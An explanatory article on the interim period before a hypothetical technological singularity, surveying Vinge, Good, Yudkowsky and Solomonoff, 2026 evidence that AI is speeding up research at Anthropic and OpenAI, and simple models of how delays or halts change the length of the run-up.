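# The interim period before a singularity: social turbulence, public education and delay

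## What the singularity is and what comes before it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older models of human affairs stop working. Most writers who expect it also expect an interim period before it, when machines already speed up research but people still decide what happens. Whether a singularity will ever come is an open question. Vernor Vinge (2005), the mathematician and novelist who did most to spread the idea, told a conference that it was "not at all a sure thing", though he also thought it the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

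### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function loses some regular property that it has nearby. People have applied the word to human history since at least the 1950s. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial article, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science and who had died in 1957. They discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not go on. Ulam describes the conversation in a single sentence of a long obituary, in his own words. He does not say when it took place or which of them chose the word "singularity", so there is rather little evidence for the common claim that von Neumann coined it.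 The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good opened his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

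Good's argument depends on a repetition that he left implicit. Ord (2026) spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. This shows that improvement could continue, but not that it would get faster, because each step might also be harder than the last. Current definitions therefore include speed explicitly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They list four frictions that could prevent one: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time, such as training runs that last for months. They think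 the feedback could overcome these frictions, but they call the evidence for this preliminary and mixed.

Most later writers start from Vinge's definition. In *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) asked how Good's runaway process would affect everyone else. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test changes in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those experiments much faster than humans would have a similar advantage over us. Vinge named four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened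 before 2005 or after 2030.

For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and that such progress, however fast, would produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. In this sense, a world with very advanced technology has not had a singularity if its most intelligent minds are still human.

### Three meanings of one word

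By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group he had co-founded. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Accelerating change is the school of thought associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, but people intuitively expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past ones did, and so they expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster could predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

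Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before. On the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who knew what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

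Another school, that of Good and Yudkowsky himself, is the intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task) before it meets physical limits.

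Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the first smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The strong horizon claim rules out such a forecast, and the strong explosion claim implies that it is far too slow.

Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability is probably the hardest to defend. A spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's moves could still make a sensible bet on who would win. And if nobody could foresee anything about the world after a singularity, nobody would have a reason to prepare for it in one way rather than another. Vinge did not really hold the claim either. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, gathered comments on the idea from thirteen people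 and passed them to Vinge for a reply. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This wording allows for some understanding, and Vinge admitted that he enjoyed speculating about the world afterwards, though he usually conceded first that he had no business doing so.

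### What the horizon is

The vocabulary suggests that something goes to infinity, and in some of the mathematics something does. Ord starts from the equation that economists commonly use for this kind of feedback, in which $A$ is the capability of AI systems and its rate of growth depends on its present level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

If $r = 1$, capability $A$ grows exponentially. If $r$ is greater than 1, $A$ passes every finite value before a definite date. For example, if $r = 2$, the starting level is 1 and $k = 0.1$ per year, then $A = 1/(1 - t/10)$. Capability doubles in the first five years, reaches 10 after nine years and reaches 100 after about nine years and eleven months. At ten years the formula is undefined.

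Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. The usual view is that the model would stop matching reality before that date, for instance because the curve bends into an S-shape as it nears some limit. The vertical line also depends on the choice of equation. With Ord's second equation, $dA/dt = A\log A$, growth is faster than any exponential, but $A$ is finite at every date. A world on this curve could still become unrecognisable within a few years, so the singularity of Vinge and his successors cannot simply be the day a curve goes vertical. Vinge made much the same point in his 2005 talk. In mathematics a singularity is a place where regularity breaks down, with or without an infinity, and in physics it is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

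An event horizon is the limit beyond which people living before the singularity cannot usefully predict. As with the horizon at sea, its distance depends on who is looking and from where. An engineer who can see a laboratory's unreleased systems can probably see a little further than a newspaper reader. A person with an enhanced brain, if there ever is one, might see further still.

The forecasting horizon also moves with the expected date of the singularity. Vinge described science-fiction writers who had once felt free to imagine galactic empires millions of years away, but who by the 1990s felt "an opaque wall across the future" that made even interplanetary settings doubtful. Their view had changed because they had come to expect superhuman minds sooner. A delay moves the horizon back by about as much as it moves the date. If people expect a singularity in 2035 and something delays it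 until 2045, humans will still make the important decisions in the years between, so people can forecast those years again, with the ordinary errors of forecasting.

### The interim period and its two edges

The interim period runs from the time when AI clearly speeds up AI research until the event horizon. The starting point comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, since the feedback loop in which AI improves AI must already be running, at least slowly. Accelerating change alone can't define the period, because a curve that just gets steeper has no natural start or end point.

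The interim period has no sharp start or end. Its start is unclear because AI's share in building AI has grown in stages. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes staff who wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. There is no obvious date when this help began to accelerate AI development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that some version of the loop already operates, but that there is no commonly agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion but are likely approaching it. An interim period can begin well before the gains reach that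 level.

The end of the interim period is even harder to identify, because it depends on the observer. Vinge mentioned a gentle scenario, called Metaman after a book by Gregory Stock, in which humanity and its networks grow together into something more than human. An audience member at a 1982 conference had told him that this version happened centuries ago.

Loose use of the term adds to the confusion. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as placing the world in its "foothills". The article closes by suggesting that the leading developers increasingly think they have passed the event horizon, but it also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. That is an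 interim period by the definitions used here, perhaps an advanced one, and Hassabis's word describes it better than Altman's.

How long the interim period could last depends heavily on the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In Vinge's 2005 talk, a soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue over exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, for example as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. Vinge found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff because it would be more like an earthquake than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning. In 1998 he had ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, just ahead of no singularity.

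In the most extreme hard takeoff scenario, there is almost no interim. Researchers adjust a few parameters on a system that has never done anything remarkable, and within a week people no longer decide much. Part of this scenario is out of date, because AI systems were visibly contributing to AI research by 2026, so there have already been precursors. But a sudden takeoff could still follow a long and fairly orderly interim. Those years would then be the only time to prepare, and there might be little warning of how abruptly they would end.

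### Two test cases

Suppose AI systems come to do most paid work but cannot do AI research, which people carry on at roughly the old pace. Unemployment might be severe and politics ugly. By the definition, though, no interim period has begun, because the systems are not helping to build better AI and no horizon is getting closer. Vinge sketched a related world as one of the ways his forecast could fail. In that world, engineers never automate design work, hardware stops improving, and society has very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. He thought it would look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress. People could adapt to the disruption in such a world at their own pace.

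The case shows that "AI research" has to include chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Even if software feedback is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, AI that improved both software and chip designs might still cause one. A world that had automated chip design but not programming could therefore be in an interim period, though probably a slower one, because building chip factories takes much longer than training models. It is also doubtful that most other jobs would be automated first. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, the commercial advantage is large, and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

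The second case is a laboratory that automates its research and tells nobody. The interim period has begun here, because the definition depends on what AI is doing, not on who knows about it. The word "clearly" therefore has to mean clear to someone with access to the laboratory's records. This case is plausible. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use such systems internally first, that substantial automation could happen without any outside visibility, and that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what companies must report. If an interim period lasted three years and the public learned of it after two, the public would have one year to respond. During the first two years, "people still decide what happens" would be true only of a few people.

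Three questions make the interim period worth studying. The first is whether it would be socially turbulent, with work, politics, institutions and shared beliefs changing faster than people can adjust. The second is whether teaching the public about the singularity in advance would help anyone steer events or would only alarm people. The third is what effect delay would have. It might postpone the singularity, lengthen the run-up to it or, less obviously, shorten that run-up.

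## How to tell whether the interim period has begun

Vinge listed symptoms of an approaching singularity, and later wrote a longer list of signs that it was not coming. Neither list includes a direct test of whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is what defines an interim period. The direct evidence on that dates mostly from 2026 and comes from inside two companies.

### The signs Vinge expected

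In 1993 Vinge predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs. Computers already handled symbolic mathematics and engineering drawing, and he thought that truly productive work was being done by an ever smaller elite. As the singularity approached, he expected the old predictions of technological unemployment to finally come true. He also expected ideas to spread ever faster and even the most radical ones to become commonplace quickly, including the idea of the singularity itself. He didn't think these signs would reveal when the singularity would arrive, and he thought its arrival might surprise even the researchers involved.

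By late 2026 the radical ideas had become commonplace. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, posted in November that "superintelligence is arriving", and the news site Common Dreams collected replies from members of Congress, academics and a podcast host. Two months earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase "as we get deeper into the singularity" in passing while commenting on the price of computers.

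All of these signs could also appear even if no singularity is coming. Machines could take over most skilled jobs without improving AI research, so job losses are weak evidence. The internet spreads ideas quickly whatever happens in AI. And people can talk about thinking machines for decades before anyone builds one. Vinge cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years.

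Wang's statement has this weakness too. He was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, which nobody had yet verified. Wang said that forthcoming models could automate AI research, which is a prediction about the next few years, not evidence that it is happening now. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lay with the people who control the software. The exchange is good evidence that the subject has reached ordinary politics, but very weak evidence about the state of AI research.

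### The signs that would count against

Vinge's counter-signs are more useful because they describe a mechanism that people can check. He took the first from a workshop in August 1992. Most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but some suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak, and Vinge's golden age without a runaway would follow. Its first sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work.

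In 2005 Vinge suggested a rule under which this could happen. The greatest possible effectiveness of software, $S$, would grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, $H$:

$$S = c\log H$$

Under this rule, each doubling of hardware improves software by the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold improvement in hardware, about ten doublings, would improve software by only ten times that amount. Vinge listed the symptoms as large software projects failing, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research.

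Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, listed the symptoms in causal order. Writing software remains a job for software engineers. Projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail so badly that money cannot hide it. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers relax their schedules, and Moore's law fails even though physics may allow further progress. A hardware plateau could also come from physical limits while software projects were succeeding, so only a plateau that followed a run of software failures would support Vinge's explanation.

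Vinge's account of how a singularity might fail to happen doesn't describe 2026 very well. Humans no longer write all software, and Clark passes on an argument that demand from AI systems will raise the price of computers, perhaps tenfold. But this only rules out the particular failure Vinge described. AI might write excellent software and still run short of data, electricity or good research ideas. A popular commercial product would also be enough to create strong demand for chips, even without a singularity.

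### How much of the work AI does

The stricter test is whether AI speeds up AI research. The easiest thing for companies to measure is how much of the work they hand over to AI, and Anthropic published a prototype index of this in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

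Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages. It found that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

The jump is probably less abrupt than it looks. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have raised much of it to AL4 at once. The rating method is also new. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard methodology and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

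The share of work done by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% took no human time and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace. Research would then go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. The part of a job that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because people have to check what the agents produce. The Decoder reported that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

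OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. According to these, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked until June 2026. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

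eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the sensible reading of the 3.1 figure, which is that it counts how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a fault that a person would have fixed in one still counts as a full workday. Other figures in OpenAI's post are closer to results. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though its supply of computing power had also grown. Fewer people posted in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions altogether.

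The same post shows how much still depends on people. The agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says its findings fit a broad internal impression that the tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it doesn't estimate by how much.

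Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how much AI had sped up research from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. But Kwa calculated that if each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about the lines of code looks like the weak point, since an agent that writes three lines where a person would have written one triples the count without doing more work.

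Surveying staff has not worked well either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about research automation in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Such acceleration is part of what defines the interim period, so a company that asks only whether AI can replace its researchers could miss the period's start.

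### What the benchmarks can show

Public tests, by contrast, measure how capable the models are. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly ten times a year. METR had already suspected such a change in its original report, but had only six data points to support it.

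The measure then reached its limit. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task in the test, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200, so the trend becomes unreadable when it is most interesting. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, also reached its limit. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

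The Epoch Capabilities Index partly avoids the problem by combining many benchmarks into a single score, which does not saturate as individual tests do. The slope of the score over time roughly measures how fast AI is improving. When Mythos appeared to put Anthropic's progress well above its earlier trend, Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. A single data point is weak evidence that a trend has changed. Anthropic had lagged on the index before and may simply have caught up. It may have made an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which brings future gains forward but cannot be repeated at the same rate. Models may be learning general skills that help on every long task. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun, though Todd did not think this was the case.

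Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development. Only evidence from inside AI companies could distinguish a feedback loop from Todd's other explanations.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR got access to some of that evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers interviewed Anthropic staff and examined the company's data on training, compute and unreleased models. They published their report on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

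The report addresses some of Todd's alternatives. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. The estimate also draws on several new models, including three that finished training between July and October. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, a pace that doubled would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

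METR noted that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. It also thought the estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks. It gave almost no weight to informal Slack polls in which employees reported working up to 12 times faster, partly because they measured individual speed rather than the pace of the whole company. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion.

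Outsiders cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that details of the speed-up would give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. Todd's catching-up explanation is hard to rule out using public information, because the comparison is between one company and its own past.

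Even so, the interim period has probably begun, at least inside Anthropic. At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, it has raised the pace by about a quarter. That is enough to meet the definition, which only requires that AI clearly speeds up the research, though it is far from compressing years into months. The case for OpenAI is weaker because it rests on usage figures and staff impressions.

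The public learned of this with some delay. METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could still have supported a case for one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models make that reading untenable. This is a mild version of a situation in which a laboratory automates its research and tells nobody. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier made the more general point that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases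 by companies, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Why forecasters give such different dates

Even if people agreed that the interim period had begun, they would still disagree about when it will end. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", defined as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for doubting that forecast. Weeks before the forecast window was due to open, METR had concluded, according to McCandlish's summary, that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The blogger thezvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts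 full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. Prescod-Weinstein expects no superintelligence at all. Vinge still thought a singularity likely, but he imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around a retirement home and asking where it was.

Some of these people are forecasting different things. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision in one field, so it could arrive on time while AI remained mediocre at biology. Anthropic's powerful AI has to be outstanding in most disciplines, but it could meet the Nobel comparison without being able to build its successor alone. Full recursive self-improvement would proceed without a human supervisor, and the system could have no special talent for chemistry. A forecaster could, without contradiction, date the three milestones several years apart, and none of those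 dates would necessarily be the date of the event horizon.

Even people who agree on which milestone they are waiting for can expect it at different dates, because the present speed of progress is uncertain. A milestone that would be four years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025 would take about three years and one month at 1.3 times that pace, and one year and four months at three times that pace. The difference is almost two years, assuming that the pace does not change again.

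## How long the interim period lasts and what a delay does to it

Delaying a singularity could either lengthen or shorten the interim period before it, which is the time people have to react once AI is speeding up research. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out a model simple enough to show both cases exactly, although its feedback runs through hardware and most current models put it in software.

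### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, imagined machines that could each do the work of a computer scientist. People would buy more machines every year, and the machines would help make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy more of them.

The model has three quantities. The research community, human and machine together, has size $c$, which is 1 at the start, when all the researchers are people. A dollar buys an amount $x$ of computing power, which is also 1 at the start. $R$ is the rate of spending on machines. If $R = 1$, one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community. Two equations connect them:

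$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

In Solomonoff's model, the community grows each year by whatever that year's money buys, and a larger community improves computers faster. He assumed that computing power per dollar doubles about every four years with human researchers alone, which gives a growth rate of $A = (\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173 per year.

The second equation is the same as $dx/dt = Acx$. Multiplying it by $R$ and replacing $Rx$ with $dc/dt$ gives $R\,dx/dt = Ac\,dc/dt$. Integrating both sides from the start gives $R(x-1) = A(c^2-1)/2$, and putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation in $c$ alone:

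$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R$$

The square makes $c$ infinite at a finite time, as in Ord's equation with an exponent of 2. Once $c$ is well above 1, a community twice as large grows about four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

Solomonoff published times to infinity of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for $R$ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. The differences of about a tenth of a year don't affect his argument.

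Most of the interim period passes before the community grows dramatically. With $R = 0.1$, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size, and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times its original size.

Solomonoff's own scenario used $R = 0.1$. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut this to $100 million by about 2025. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinity point around 2036.

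Like most later writers, he took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail as that point approaches. He thought the weak assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, because this had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed, enough to cause severe "future shock", the strain of too much change in too short a time.

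His starting date falls in 2025, but this is not much evidence for the model. In an afterword, Solomonoff admitted that brain-equivalent hardware might cost 3 to 10 times what he had assumed. He also thought he might have overestimated the size of machine needed by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine can work together better than separate people can. The scenario also needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years.

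### Postponing, stretching and overhang

The calculations below use the same equations to illustrate the effects of different delays. Solomonoff did not discuss these cases, and the results are not forecasts. The run-up here means the time from the first machine researchers to the infinity point. It is a little longer than the interim period, which begins only when the machines clearly speed up the work.

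Suppose first that all progress stops for four years, including progress in hardware. When work resumes, $c$ and $x$ are unchanged, so the infinity point comes four years later and the run-up still takes 11 years. This delay postpones the run-up, giving people four more years before it starts but no more time once the machines are at work.

If spending falls tenfold and stays there, the run-up stretches from 11.0 to 21.4 years. It only about doubles because computing keeps getting cheaper. Even if nobody bought any machines, falling prices alone would make up for the cut in a little over 13 years.

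Suppose that people stop buying AI researchers for four years but hardware keeps improving at its old pace. Computing power per dollar doubles during the halt, so when spending resumes, the old budget buys machines twice as fast and $R$ is effectively 0.2. The run-up then takes 8.6 years. The halt therefore delays the infinity point by 1.6 years, from 11.0 to 12.6, but shortens the run-up by 2.4 years. The unused improvement that accumulates during a halt is called an overhang.

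When the delay begins also matters a lot. The table compares delays that begin at the start with those that begin once the community has reached ten times its original size.

| Intervention | Run-up, from the start | Date moves by | Remaining run-up, from $c = 10$ | Date moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 years | – | 1.2 years | – |
| Everything freezes for four years | 11.0 years | 4.0 years | 1.2 years | 4.0 years |
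| Spending falls tenfold for good | 21.4 years | 10.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| Spending stops for four years, hardware keeps improving | 8.6 years | 1.6 years | 3 weeks | 2.9 years |

A tenfold cut adds more than ten years if it comes at the start, but only about one year if it comes late. The three-week figure comes from an extreme case in which the existing machines keep working on hardware throughout the halt, and a community ten times as large doubles computing power per dollar ten times in those four years. Nobody is likely to arrange a halt in quite that way, but the direction of the result makes sense. If people stop one half of a feedback loop and leave the other running, progress builds up in the running half, and more builds up the later they stop the first.

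The size of these effects depends on the constant $A$. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years instead of four, the undisturbed run-up would take 6.9 years, and a four-year halt in spending at the start would cut it to 4.3. Past prices give a fair idea of how fast hardware has improved, but there is much less evidence for Solomonoff's assumption that a hundred times as many researchers would improve it a hundred times as fast.

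His equations also leave out customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI raises output or a company's revenue, and the money pays for more computing power and data. A halt in AI work would weaken this loop, so hardware would probably improve more slowly. A real halt might therefore fall somewhere between pure postponement and the overhang case, depending on how much of the demand for chips comes from AI.

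### Feedback through software

Solomonoff's feedback loop requires people to make and buy new computers. In the scenario Forethought calls the classic one, the feedback is in software, which can improve while running on existing computers. That loop could run much faster because it doesn't depend on manufacturing.

Whether it speeds up depends mainly on the returns to software research, usually written $r$. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the simplest version, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, and if $Q$ is the total research done so far, then

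$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^r$$

Solomonoff's equation has the same form for large $c$, with $r = 2$. Each doubling of $Q$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. At $r = 0.8$, each takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. At $r = 1.2$, each takes about 13% less time. If the next doubling took one year, that doubling and all later ones together would take 7.7 years at $r = 1.2$, but only 16 months at $r = 3$. A fairly modest difference in $r$ can therefore change the length of the run-up from most of a decade to little more than a year, as long as software doesn't reach its limits first.

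The published estimates don't settle which it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares several of them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a range of 1 to 4, while the estimate from research on computer chess is 0.83 and one from language models is 1.89. These estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to AI researchers is an extrapolation even where the data are good.

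Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built a model around $r$ and three other inputs: how much software progress speeds up when companies first deploy AI that can automate the research, how far software is from its ultimate limits, and how much the benefit of extra researchers falls when they work in parallel. Their central value for $r$ is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guess that there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. Growth in computing power over the same period would add to this.

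Davidson and Houlden call their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its specific numbers. The distance to the limits of software is especially hard to estimate. They asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a later comment thread, one of them agreed that the uncertainty about these limits is far wider than the range in the simulations. The limits affect how far an explosion goes more than whether it starts. If software soon reached them, a fast burst could end well short of the event horizon, and the interim period would continue at the pace of hardware progress.

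A single number for returns may also hide a bottleneck. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers must spread their work over more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow. With fixed hardware and a fixed human staff, a self-sustaining acceleration needs high enough returns on both capability and efficiency.

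To estimate the return on efficiency, Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by growth in research staff, 0.86 a year. The result is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The estimated return on capability is well above it, at 3.45. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and assumes that humans will always do some of the tasks.

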